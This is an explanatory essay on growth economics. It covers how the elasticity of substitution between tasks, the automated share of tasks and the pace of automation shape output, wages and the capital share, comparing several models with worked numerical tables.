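With other inputs fixed, perfecting cognitive work would add 19% to output at σ = 0.3 but 158% at σ = 0.7. Economists don't observe σ directly, because national accounts record what firms spend on workers and machines, not on each task. They start from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, for which they have half a century of estimates.

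### Estimates for capital and labour

The capital–labour elasticity, here called e, is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of renting capital. Young (2025) reports in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* that in US private industry between 1987 and 2021, capital grew by 1.7% a year relative to labour, while wages grew by 0.9% a year relative to the cost of capital. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an apparent e of 1.9.

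That answer is right only if technology improved capital and labour equally. In a CES function of capital and labour,

growth of K/L = e × growth of relative wages + (e − 1) × b,

where b is the growth of capital's productivity minus the growth of labour's. If b is zero, e is 1.9. If b is −2.5% a year, e is 0.5, and the formula fits the same data equally well. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data on output, inputs and their pay cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers therefore need either an extra assumption about technology or a difference in wages that has nothing to do with technology.

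Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, take the second approach by comparing US manufacturing plants in places with different wages. Because local wages may partly reflect local technology, they isolate wage differences that have other causes, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. Plants that face higher wages use more capital per worker, with an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5.

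A whole sector substitutes more than its plants do. When wages rise, plants that rely on machines gain a cost advantage and win customers from plants that rely on workers. In the simplest version of the model,

sector elasticity = (1 − χ) × plant elasticity + χ × elasticity of demand.

Here χ measures how much plants differ in their mix of capital and labour. It is zero if they all use the same mix, and one if every plant uses only capital or only labour. For example, with a χ of 0.05, a plant elasticity of 0.4 and a demand elasticity of 4, the sector's elasticity is 0.58. Oberfield and Raval estimate that the elasticity for US manufacturing is 0.5 to 0.7, and that it declined slightly between 1972 and 2007.

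Young instead assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital, labour and purchased inputs are unrelated to one another. With data on 61 industries, this gives an elasticity of around 0.5. Young calls the assumption heroic, but notes that every estimate from data of this kind needs a strong one.

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021), the largest survey of estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, collected 3,186 of them from 121 studies. If each study counts equally, the average is 0.9, close to the Cobb–Douglas value of 1. But imprecise studies tended to report larger elasticities, which suggests publication bias. An imprecise estimate has to be large to be statistically significant, and researchers are more likely to publish significant results. Correcting for this bias lowers the average to 0.5.

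Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to studies with better methods. They favoured comparisons between industries over comparisons between countries, and studies that used information on firms' demand for capital over studies that looked only at labour. The average fell to 0.3, with 0.6 as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. They concede that the choice of best methods is subjective, so the case for 0.3 is weaker than the case for a value below 1.

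Some estimates do exceed 1. Oberfield and Raval cite Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of 1.25, which is based on differences in the price of capital between countries. The elasticity may also depend on the type of capital. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian finds that in a panel of European countries, information technology and intellectual property together substitute for labour, with an elasticity above 1, while traditional capital complements it. If AI resembles information technology and intellectual property, an average across all types of capital understates how easily firms can replace workers with AI.

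### From capital and labour to tasks

None of these figures measures σ between tasks. When wages rise, firms can shift production towards goods and methods that use more of the tasks machines already do, which is the response σ measures. They can also give machines some of the tasks that people were doing. The capital–labour elasticity may include both responses, so in a task model it is an upper bound on σ.

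For example, suppose machines do 50 of 100 tasks, σ is 0.3, and wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital. If firms keep the same division of tasks, capital per worker rises by 2.9%. If they also automate one more task, machines do 51 tasks and workers do 49, and capital per worker rises by 7.1% in total. An economist who saw only the totals would estimate an elasticity of 0.72. If firms automated three more tasks, the estimate would be about 1.6, even though σ was still 0.3. Jerbashian's result is therefore compatible with tasks being strong complements, provided that information technology takes over tasks easily.

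Jones and Tonetti use this argument to justify their baseline σ of 0.3, but it doesn't establish how far σ lies below the measured elasticity. A σ of 0.3 is consistent with Oberfield and Raval's 0.5 to 0.7, but if the capital–labour elasticity is itself 0.3, σ should be lower, perhaps closer to the 0.2 in a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. The gap also depends on how much task reassignment an estimate captures. A method that treats reassignment as a change in technology would give a figure close to σ.

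Young's results suggest that such reassignment was common. With an elasticity of 0.5, the US figures above imply that capital became about 0.9% less productive each year. In a task model, this could happen even though machines were improving, because firms were spreading their capital over more tasks. Young also finds that measured capital productivity tends to fall when labour productivity rises, as it would if firms were moving tasks from people to machines.

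Jones and Tonetti's reconstruction of US growth gives a different reason to doubt a high σ. When machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate on the rest. In the model, this raises labour-augmenting productivity by at least x/(1 − σ) a year, where x is the fraction of the remaining labour tasks that firms automate each year. Jones and Tonetti put x at 1.7% for private business since 1950. At σ = 0.3, automation then accounts for 2.4 percentage points of growth in labour-augmenting productivity, slightly more than the 2.3% they measure. At σ = 0.5 it accounts for 3.4 points, so all other sources of productivity, including people's skill at their tasks, must together have worsened by at least 0.9% a year. At σ = 0.9 the contribution would be 17 points, which is hardly credible.

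This argument is only as reliable as the estimate of x, which Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each decade. If automation were actually half as fast, a σ of 0.5 would fit well.

None of this evidence measures the elasticity between cognitive tasks and all others, which the calculation for cognitive work requires. Capital–labour estimates measure substitution between what machines do and what people do, but people also do many of the non-cognitive tasks. The models assume the same σ for every pair of tasks.

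### Computers' share of income

Capital per worker changes slowly, but the amount of computing has grown enormously within a few decades, so computers offer a test of what happens when an input becomes very cheap. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US private business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. If σ were 1 or above, cheaper computing would not have lowered the share. Computers also took over new tasks during this period, which would have raised it, so the fall is fairly good evidence that σ is below 1.

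The fall from 4.3% to 3.0% is much weaker evidence of how far σ is below 1. With σ at 0.3 and a fixed set of tasks, computing would have had to grow by only 17% relative to other inputs to cause the whole fall. It grew by vastly more, so either computers took over new tasks, which offset nearly all of the decline that a σ of 0.3 implies, or σ is close to 1. If computing had grown 1,000-fold and computers had taken over no new tasks, the same fall would imply a σ of 0.95.

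The series comes from data that the Bureau of Labor Statistics released in December 2024, so it misses most of the boom in AI investment. Economists could not determine σ from a higher share in later years alone, because AI takes over tasks from people, which raises the share of income paid to computers at any σ. They would also need to know what happened to spending on the tasks computers already did.

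Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looks for signs across the whole economy that information (computing and what it produces) can easily replace labour, energy, materials and other conventional inputs. Nordhaus argues that if it can, growth may become extremely rapid as computing improves, but otherwise further improvements eventually stop mattering.

Easy substitution should make productivity and wages grow faster and faster, push capital's share of income towards 100%, and keep raising information's share of the capital stock. Nordhaus found that productivity and wage growth had slowed. The two shares were rising, but at that pace they would take about a century or more to reach the levels the theory predicts. He concluded that a singularity, meaning a sharp and lasting acceleration of growth, was not near. US productivity growth has since picked up, but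 only to its post-war average.

Tests like these can miss a σ above 1 for a long time. Suppose information's share of income is 5%, σ is 1.25, and the quantity of information grows 20% a year faster than that of other inputs. Information's share would take about 80 years to reach one half. But it would rise throughout that period, whereas the share paid to computers has fallen.

### Whether past estimates apply to abundant AI

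The evidence on capital and labour covers far smaller increases than AI might bring. In Young's data, capital per unit of labour rose by less than 80% over 34 years.

A CES function assumes that σ is constant, but other functions let it vary. Growiec and Mućk (2015) devised a family of production functions in which the elasticity varies with, for example, the ratio of capital to labour, and estimated them on post-war US data. A change in σ that begins early could matter a great deal. At σ = 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive tasks cuts their cost share from a third to 9%. If σ then rose to 1, increasing cognitive output to 1,000 times its original level would double total output instead of raising it by 19%.

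Defenders of a low σ can point to computers, which have grown in abundance far more than anything in the capital–labour data. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. This comparison is weak evidence, because even at σ = 1, with 3% of income going to computers, that increase would raise output by only 74%. The fall in computers' share of income is better evidence for a low σ.

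Jones and Tonetti also defend a σ below 1 by arguing that otherwise perfecting a single task would make output infinite. This is a good reason to expect a limit eventually, but it gives little evidence about how high the limit is, or about σ over the range that AI might cover in the next few decades.

A related objection is that firms reorganise production over time. Oberfield and Raval calculate that when firms in their model can also choose among new technologies, the elasticity between capital and labour lies between their baseline estimate and 1. Comparing existing plants may therefore understate how much the economy adjusts over decades.

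Reorganisation can also remove a task altogether. Selling music once required people to press discs, ship them and put them on shelves. Streaming replaced most of this work with data transmission. If shipping discs counts as a task, then a different task, transmitting data, replaced it, and σ between the two was high. If the task is "deliver music to the listener", machines now do the same task in a better way. Jones and Tonetti define tasks in the second way, so they count tilling the soil as one task whether a farmer uses a hand tool, an ox and plough or a satellite-guided tractor. Broad definitions make a low σ more plausible, but they also make it more likely that AI can improve a task that seemed out of its reach.

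σ may also differ from one pair of tasks to another. Video calls replace some business travel, and better route planning saves fuel and vehicles, but neither does much for a patient who needs to be lifted out of bed. Suppose a third of spending goes to cognitive tasks, a third to tasks that cognitive work can replace with an elasticity above 1, and a third to tasks that complement all the others with a σ of 0.3. Perfecting the cognitive tasks would then raise output by up to 60%, compared with 19% if σ were 0.3 throughout. What matters in this case is the cost share of the tasks that cognitive work can neither do nor replace.

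Coey objects more generally that AI may change parameters that economists treat as structural, meaning that they stay fixed while the rest of the economy changes. Economists estimate these parameters from more than 40 years of data. Coey's examples concern research, where AI might help scientists combine earlier findings or choose better hypotheses, but the same could be true of σ. Jones would presumably reply, as in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI system that made those decisions well would remove the weak link by automating it, even if σ stayed the same.

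Uncertainty about σ alone is not a reason to expect explosive growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against high confidence in that estimate, partly because it too applies economic models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

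## How growth depends on the share and pace of automation

The elasticity σ affects how much output rises when machines perfect a given set of tasks. How fast the economy grows, and for how long, also depends on β, the share of tasks that machines already do, and x, the fraction of the remaining tasks that they take over each year. Aghion and colleagues built a model of how β and x affect growth, and Jones and Tonetti later extended it.

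### Spreading capital and labour over tasks

In the model, tasks combine through a CES function with σ below 1, and every task has the same weight. As in the version of Zeira's model described earlier, one unit of labour or capital produces one unit of a task, and the economy invests a constant fraction of its output. Because the tasks are alike, capital spreads evenly over the automated ones and labour spreads evenly over the rest. Counting the whole list of tasks as one, each automated task gets K/β units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − β) units of labour. Output is then

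Y = A · [ β(K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 0.5 and A is 1, this simplifies to Y = 1/(β²/K + (1 − β)²/L). Suppose labour is fixed at one unit and capital at three, while machines do a growing share of the tasks.

| Automated share β | Capital per automated task | Labour per remaining task | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.57 | 2.04 |
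| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 10 | 3.57 | 0.13 |

When β rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the same capital is spread over more tasks, so each automated task gets less. But workers have fewer tasks and can put more labour into each. Output rises by 19% because the workers' tasks were the ones limiting it.

The gains end at a β of 0.75, where every task gets four units of its input. Beyond that point the machines' tasks are the scarce ones, and spreading capital over still more tasks would lower output. Automation therefore raises output only if

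K/β > L/(1 − β).

Trammell and Korinek distinguish the tasks machines can do from the tasks they actually do. If machines could do 90% of the tasks in this example, firms would still use them for only 75%, and output would stay at 4. At a β of 0.75, an extra unit of capital adds as much to output as an extra unit of labour and both earn 1, so firms have no reason to automate further. This is a version of Zeira's point that a firm buys a machine only if it costs less than the worker it replaces.

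The wage in the table falls even though output rises, because the capital stock is fixed. At a β of 0.6, 12.5% more capital would restore the wage to its original level of 2.25.

### Why automation resembles better labour

Collecting the β terms turns the model into an ordinary production function with two inputs, Y = A · F(BK, CL), where

B = (1/β)^(1/(1−σ)) and C = (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)).

B acts as the productivity of capital and C as the productivity of labour. When β rises, C rises and B falls. In the example, increasing β from 0.5 to 0.6 raises C from 4 to 6.25 and lowers B from 4 to 2.8. Automation therefore looks like labour-augmenting change combined with a decline in the productivity of capital, even though no machine has become less productive. If σ were above 1, B would rise and C would fall, so automation would look like an improvement in capital.

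US data fit the case with σ below 1. Jones and Tonetti, like Young, find that the measured productivity of capital fell. In their data, it fell by 1.0% a year in private business between 1950 and 2023.

The result also helps reconcile Uzawa's theorem with what automation really looks like. Under the theorem, balanced growth requires labour-augmenting change, which seems to imply that people work faster and faster beside machines that never improve. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, calls this image absurd and praises the model for the reconciliation.

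### The limit when the automated share stays fixed

Suppose β stops rising but capital keeps accumulating. The machines' tasks eventually become so plentiful that only the people's tasks limit output, and Y approaches A · C · L. Compared with an economy in which people do everything, output can therefore rise at most by a factor of

(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)).

This is the earlier formula for a single movable input, with β in place of the cost share. The two are equal here because, when people do all the tasks and the tasks are alike, each task's share of spending equals its share of the task list.

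| Automated share β | Highest output at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 95% | 72 | 400 | 160,000 |
| 99% | 720 | 10,000 | 100 million |

A 72-fold increase would take 216 years at 2% growth. But the table starts from an economy without machines, and modern economies have already made some of these gains. A calculation that starts from the present needs only the capital share and the fraction of today's human tasks that machines will take over. With Jones and Tonetti's capital share of 42% and a σ of 0.3, the limit would be 3.4 times present output if machines took over half of those tasks, about 9 times if they took over three quarters, and about 91 times if they took over 95%.

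At 2% growth, an economy would need about 112 years to reach a limit of 9 times its present output, so the limit might hardly matter for several generations. At 10% growth, it would reach the limit in only 23 years.

An economy also needs a lot of capital to approach its limit. With σ at 0.5 and β at 0.9, the limit is 100 times the output of one unit of labour working without machines. Nine units of capital per unit of labour give 10 times that output, 81 units give 50 times, and 810 units give 91 times.

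Suppose the economy invests 21% of its output, 5% of its capital wears out each year, and β jumps from 0.5 to 0.9. Output more than quadruples at once, because the economy already has plenty of capital and can now use it for more tasks. Investment then builds up the capital that the newly automated tasks can use, so growth starts at 14% a year and drops below 1% after about 29 years. Output ends up about 21 times as high as before the jump, at 81% of the new limit.

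Growth then stops, unless people become better at the remaining tasks. If people improve at them by 1% a year, output per person eventually grows by 1% a year, whether machines do half the tasks or 99% of them.

### Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks

For growth to continue without improvement in the tasks themselves, β has to keep rising. Aghion and colleagues assume that machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year. The number of tasks left to people then shrinks at the rate x but never reaches zero. B approaches 1, so the fall in measured capital productivity comes to an end, while C keeps growing at the rate x/(1 − σ). In the long run, the only technical change left is labour-augmenting, as Uzawa's theorem requires. If population and A are constant, output grows at

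G = x/(1 − σ).

When x is 1% and σ is 0.5, growth is 2%. Half of this comes from concentrating labour on 1% fewer tasks each year. The other half comes from machines taking over weak links, the tasks that were holding down output.

The capital share also settles at a constant level. If the economy invests a fraction i of its output and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, then

capital share = ((G + d)/i)^((1−σ)/σ).

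The next table again assumes a σ of 0.5, investment of 21% and wear and tear of 5%.

| Pace of automation x | Long-run growth of output | Long-run capital share | Long-run growth of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 33% | 2% |
| 2% | 4% | 43% | 4% |
| 5% | 10% | 71% | 10% |
| 7% | 14% | 90% | 14% |
| 10% | 16% | approaches 100% | 12% |
| 20% | 16% | approaches 100% | 0% |

The first row has the same outcome as a 500-year simulation by Aghion and colleagues. The simulation starts with no automation, and the capital share rises gradually from zero to about one third. Machines end up doing almost every task, but workers still receive about two thirds of income. When people do only 1% of the tasks, that 1% accounts for about 67% of all spending because the automated tasks have become so cheap.

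In the last two rows, the pace of automation is above 8%, and machines become able to do new tasks faster than the economy can build machines to do them. Capital becomes the scarce input. Output is then proportional to capital, and growth stays at 16% (the 21% of output that the economy invests minus the 5% that wears out) even if automation speeds up. Faster automation does slow wage growth, and above a pace of 16% wages stop growing. Firms then use people for some of the tasks machines could do, and a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same work.

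The capital shares in the table depend on the assumption that a unit of capital produces one unit of a task per year. If it produced two, the capital share in the first row would be 17%, and capital would become scarce only above a pace of 18.5%. Below that pace, the growth rates would not change, since they depend only on x and σ.

Jones and Tonetti's estimates of x since 1987 range from 1.6% a year in retail trade to 4.2% in the computer industry. If the whole economy automated its tasks at the computer industry's pace, the formula would give growth of 6% a year at σ = 0.3. This figure leaves out improvements in the machines themselves, which have been especially fast in that industry.

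### Whether the pace would stay constant

If x is constant, machines take over fewer tasks each year. At a pace of 1%, raising β from 50% to 75% takes 69 years, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. Both steps halve the number of tasks left to people, so both raise C by the same factor.

If machines instead took over 1% of the original tasks every year, x would be 2% when half of the tasks were left and 10% when a tenth were left. Growth would speed up, and automation would be complete after a century. If the last tasks were so difficult that x fell towards zero, growth would fade. Balanced growth therefore depends on an assumption about how difficult the remaining tasks are, and the model contains no reason why x should stay constant.

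Aghion and colleagues considered modelling automation as the result of research, but decided against it because the outcome would depend on detailed assumptions that economists don't yet know how to choose. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) assumes that data accumulate as machines perform tasks, and that these data make the machines more productive. When tasks are complements, capital flows disproportionately to the tasks with little data, so these tasks keep up with the others. The automated share then rises steadily towards 100%. The capital share also approaches 100%, as it does in the last two rows of the table, rather than stopping at a third. So even with σ below 1, whether the labour share stays constant depends on what drives automation.

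### How much the economy invests

The constant investment rate is another simplification. In a review of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, the economist Seth Benzell called this assumption poorly grounded and described research in which automation can make later generations poorer. In that research, young people save part of their wages for retirement, and old people spend what they have. When automation moves income from wages to capital, the young have less to save, and investment can fall enough to outweigh the gain in productivity.

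In the table, halving investment from 21% to 10.5% of output would leave growth at 2% if the pace of automation were 1%, although the capital share would rise from 33% to 67%. At a pace of 5%, the same cut would lower growth from 10% to 5.5%, because capital would then be the scarce input. Faster automation therefore needs more investment to have its full effect on growth.

Investment might also rise. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income now save a larger share of their income than people who live mainly on wages. A shift of income towards capital would then increase saving. The effect on investment depends on who owns the machines, which the model leaves out.

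### A constant capital share with accelerating growth

The balanced path has another weakness. It requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, so A can't grow. Aghion and colleagues therefore also let A grow, and look for the pace of automation that would keep the capital share constant. In the model,

capital share / labour share = (β/(1 − β))^(1/σ) · (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ).

A higher β raises the capital share because machines do more of the tasks. More capital per worker lowers it, because the machines' tasks become cheaper and people buy only a little more of them. At σ = 0.5, if capital per worker doubles, β has to rise from 50% to about 59% to keep the shares unchanged. In general, the capital share stays constant if

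x = β · (1 − σ) · growth of capital per worker.

If automation follows this rule, output per worker grows at

G = growth of A + β · growth of capital per worker.

When capital grows about as fast as output, growth is roughly the growth rate of A divided by 1 − β, which is Zeira's formula with β in place of α. If A grows at 2% a year, growth is about 4% when machines do half of the tasks and about 5% when they do 60%. The true figures are slightly lower, because capital lags behind output when growth is speeding up. In Zeira's model, the capital share would be 50% in the first case and 60% in the second. In this model it stays the same, because σ is below 1 and the machines' tasks keep getting cheaper.

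A stable capital share therefore does not guarantee stable growth. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the capital share stays constant for 150 years while growth rises faster and faster. Automation then stops, leaving A as the only source of lasting growth, so growth falls back towards 2%, and the capital share declines as capital accumulates.

These results make it hard for the model to match both of Kaldor's facts, steady growth and steady income shares. If A improves steadily while automation continues, the growth rate, the capital share, or both tend to rise. Both can stay steady if machines improve at exactly the rate that offsets the thinner spread of capital.

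### Automation in bursts

Aghion and colleagues also try a version in which automation stops and starts. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year for 30 years, then none for the next 30, and the cycle repeats. A grows by 0.4% a year throughout. During a burst of automation, growth is high and the capital share rises. When the burst ends, growth drops but the capital share declines only gradually, so the early years of a pause combine slow growth with a high capital share. Aghion and colleagues note that this resembles the United States in the years before they wrote.

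The resemblance is weak evidence for the model. They say themselves that different values for the growth of A and the pace of automation can produce a wide range of outcomes, including a capital share that rises over time instead of falling. Trammell calls the simulation ad hoc and says it is no surprise if fluctuations in automation cause fluctuations in growth.

Trammell also thinks the simulation did not need to fix the rising capital share in the simpler version, where x is constant and the share rises over time towards a limit well below 100%. The economist Thomas Piketty has documented a historical rise in the capital share, which coincided with a rise in capital relative to output. If the set of automated tasks were fixed, that combination would imply that capital and labour are substitutes, contrary to most direct estimates. A rising β can produce the same combination even when σ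 is below 1.

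## Better machines, more automated tasks and new tasks for people

On the balanced path with a constant pace of automation, machines take over more tasks without getting better at any of them. Real machines do improve, which makes steady growth harder to explain because of Uzawa's theorem.

### Uzawa's theorem

The theorem requires technical change to be labour-augmenting on net. Suppose that on a balanced path, output and capital both double over 35 years while the number of workers stays the same. With the old technology, doubling capital alone would have less than doubled output, but doubling both capital and labour would have exactly doubled it. The economy therefore produces as much as the old technology would have with twice the capital and twice the workers, so technical change has had the same effect as doubling the number of workers, whatever form it took.

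If each machine had also become twice as productive, effective capital would have quadrupled while effective labour doubled. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.5, an initial capital share of one third would have fallen to one fifth, and growth would not have been balanced.

The Cobb–Douglas function is an exception, because in it, better machines have the same effect as better workers. With a capital share of one third, doubling the productivity of capital raises output exactly as much as making workers 41% more productive. But Cobb–Douglas assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, and most estimates are lower.

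Automation lowers the measured productivity of capital, while better machines raise it. If the two effects cancel, only the labour-augmenting effect of automation remains on net.

### Machines that improve while they take on more tasks

In Jones and Liu's growth model (*A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, 2024), all progress happens in capital. Machines take over more tasks and get better at the tasks they already do.

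The effect on the capital share is easiest to see when all machines are equally good. Let r be the yearly cost of renting a unit of capital, and z the amount of a task that it performs in a year. One unit of an automated task then costs r/z. With prices measured in units of output and the whole list of tasks counted as one, CES buyers spend a fraction p^(1−σ) of their budget on a task with price p. Adding this up over the automated tasks gives

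capital share = β · (r/z)^(1−σ) = β/Z, where Z = (z/r)^(1−σ).

Z is an index of how productive machines are for what they cost. At σ = 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| | β | Z | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 1.8 | 33% |
| Machines take over more tasks | 0.8 | 1.8 | 44% |
| Machines become 78% more productive | 0.6 | 2.4 | 25% |
| Both | 0.8 | 2.4 | 33% |

But β cannot exceed 1, so with the capital share at one third, Z cannot exceed 3. This seems to mean that machines must eventually stop improving.

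Machines can improve forever because, when they differ in quality, Z is an average over all automated tasks, and newly automated tasks lower it. A firm automates a task once a machine costs slightly less than the people who do it. At that point the machine is still poor value compared with machines in tasks that firms automated long ago.

Let machines improve by m a year at every task they already do. The cost share of those tasks then shrinks by a fraction (1 − σ)m a year. Meanwhile, machines take over a fraction x of the tasks people do, and with them a fraction x of labour's share of income. If a new machine at first costs as much as the people it replaces, the capital share s stays constant when

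x · (1 − s) = (1 − σ) · m · s.

With σ at 0.5, a capital share of one third and an automation rate x of 1% a year, machines must improve by 4% a year. TFP then grows by a third of 4%, or 1.33%, and reinvestment raises growth in output per worker to 2%. The 2% equals x/(1 − σ), the growth rate in the model where machines never improve.

In this example, automating a task saves nothing at first, and all the growth comes from later improvements to the machine. But if machines took over no more tasks, their share of spending would shrink and further improvements would soon add very little. People's remaining tasks become fewer but more expensive, so automating even a small batch of them shifts a substantial share of spending to machines.

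In Jones and Liu's model, firms' research drives both kinds of progress, and the profit motive can keep them balanced. The value of a better machine depends on how much buyers spend on the task it does. If the capital share is 40%, making all machines 10% more productive saves buyers about 4% of output. At a 20% share, the same improvement saves only about 2%, so automating more of people's work becomes relatively more attractive. This pushes the capital share back towards its balanced level, unless one kind of research becomes much harder than the other.

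The same arithmetic may explain why computing has had a limited effect on the whole economy, one of the puzzles that Jones and Liu address. If computers account for 3% of spending, become 30% more productive every year and take over no new tasks, they add 0.9 percentage points to TFP growth in the first year. At σ = 0.5, their cost share falls by about 15% a year, so after ten years they add only about 0.2 points. To keep adding 0.9 points, they would have to take over tasks worth 0.45% of all spending every year.

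Jones and Liu also apply their framework to the slowdown in productivity growth and the fall in the labour share. Zeira's model cannot produce both at once, because a rising capital share speeds up growth in that model. In Jones and Liu's model, both occur if machines improve more slowly but automation continues at the same pace. If machines in the earlier example improved by 2% a year instead of 4%, and the rental cost of capital stayed the same, wage growth would fall from 2% to 1% and the labour share would decline by about a third of a percentage point a year.

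### New tasks for people

In that model, people work on a shrinking part of a fixed list of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) let the list change in *The Race between man and machine*. As machines take over old tasks, firms create new ones in which people have an advantage. Each new task replaces the oldest task on the list, which a machine was doing.

If firms automate 2% of the list every year and also replace 2% of it with new tasks, β stays constant. At a β of 0.6, people always do 40% of the tasks, but those tasks change as new ones replace the whole list over 50 years. If people are twice as productive in their tasks at the end of the 50 years as they were in their tasks at the start, output grows by 1.4% a year. New tasks make workers more productive directly, which is the kind of change Uzawa's theorem requires.

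The balance fails if new tasks arrive too slowly. If firms created new tasks equal to only 1% of the list each year while still automating 2%, people would have no tasks left after 40 years.

The balance is stable only if firms respond to a shortage of human tasks by creating tasks faster than they automate them. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that profit-seeking firms will tend to do this. Automation raises productivity more than wages, so labour becomes cheaper relative to what it produces. This makes it more profitable to create new tasks that use labour and less profitable to automate further.

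How quickly the balance returns depends on how strongly firms respond. Suppose a burst of automation cuts people's share of tasks from 40% to 30%. If new tasks then outpace automation by 0.5% of all tasks in the first year, and by proportionally less as the gap closes, half the gap is gone after 14 years. If firms instead responded by automating even faster, the gap would widen until people had no tasks left.

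Acemoglu (2024), in *Capital and Wages*, reviews a more general result of this kind. When an input becomes more plentiful, profit-seeking developers shift towards technology that makes better use of it. This shift helps workers when automation has left many of them competing for few tasks, but hurts them when capital becomes more plentiful, because developers then have more reason to automate.

Capital can become so cheap relative to labour that machines cost less than people even in the newest tasks. Firms then automate everything in the long run. Creating tasks for people is no longer profitable, so it no longer restores the balance.

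With technology held fixed, more capital always raises wages, as long as markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output. In Acemoglu's growth model, however, firms choose both how much to automate and how fast to make labour more productive, and a higher saving rate leads them to automate more. Wages fall at first, then start rising again, but at a permanently slower rate than before.

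Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that nothing guarantees that new tasks will keep up with automation. Their argument shows which way incentives push, but how strongly they push is an empirical question.

### When data drive automation

In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines produce data as they work, and these data improve the machines and allow more tasks to be automated. People also produce data as they work, which helps train the machines that replace them.

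In a simple case, the economy has one unit of labour and one unit of capital, all tasks are alike, and σ is 0.5. Data make machines equally productive at every task. The next table compares an economy that can use machines for only half of its tasks with one that uses them wherever they are cheaper than labour.

| Machine productivity | Output, machines confined to half the tasks | Wage | Capital share | Output, machines used freely | Wage | Capital share |
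|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 25% | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 9 | 3.6 | 3.24 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 99 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 99% |

When machines are confined to half the tasks, people's tasks limit output, and nearly all income eventually goes to workers. If firms can instead use machines freely, they keep automating until a machine and a person cost the same for each task. The cost of renting capital then rises as fast as machines improve, so Z stays at 1 and the capital share equals β. The wage never rises, because a machine can always do the same work at the same cost.

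Tasks in the full model differ in how much data is available on them and how much machines learn from it. A parameter η, between 0 and 1, measures the returns to data. Doubling the data on a task multiplies machine productivity on that task by 2^η, so if η is 0.2, machines become 15% more productive. Automation eventually covers all tasks if σ is at most 1/η, which is 5 in this example. Since 1/η is always above 1, this condition holds whenever tasks are complements (σ < 1).

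Suppose automation stopped at 95% of tasks. The output of those tasks would become ever more plentiful, and the cost of renting capital would fall towards zero relative to wages. People doing the other 5% would keep producing data, so machines would keep getting better at those tasks too. Eventually using a machine for some of them would cost less than employing a person, and automation would resume.

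If σ is above 1/η and machines learn much better from data in some tasks than in others, capital concentrates in the tasks with the most data. Automation then stops short of 100%, and wages grow without limit. So complementarity between tasks, which protects wages when β is fixed, holds them down here.

If the capital stock is fixed, the last tasks take a very long time to automate. The fraction of tasks left to people eventually falls in proportion to time raised to the power −η/(1 − η). With η at 0.2, halving that fraction takes 15 times as long as the process has already run. The pace of automation would be about 2.5% a year after ten years but only 0.25% after a hundred, and growth would fade with it. Firms also ignore the benefit that their data bring to others. When tasks are complements, a planner who counted this benefit would at first put more capital than the market does into the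 tasks with little data.

If the economy can also build more capital, output instead becomes infinite at a finite date, even with a low σ and steeply diminishing returns to data, while wages still stagnate. Output grows this fast because more capital produces more data, which never wear out and make all capital more productive. *Data-Driven Automation* proves this result for an economy in which all tasks are alike.

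These results hold only if more data keep making machines better at every task, without limit. The model's returns to data are based on research on how AI systems' prediction errors shrink as their training data grow. The model also assumes that productivity rises as those errors fall, which the paper calls a substantial assumption. A system that makes half as many errors might still need a person to check everything it does.

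Data also make it less certain that new tasks will protect workers. A new task comes with no data of its own, so people have an advantage at first, but doing the task creates the data that machines need. If machines can also learn it from data on similar, older tasks, they may take it over almost as soon as it appears.

### Evidence that could separate the models

The models predict different long-run outcomes when tasks are complements:

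| Model | Automated share | Capital share | Wages | What would upset steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Liu | approaches 100% | constant | grow with output | machine improvement and automation get out of step |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | constant, below 100% | constant | grow with output | too few new tasks, or very cheap capital |
| *Data-Driven Automation* | approaches 100% | approaches 100% | stagnate | growth is never steady: it fades or explodes |

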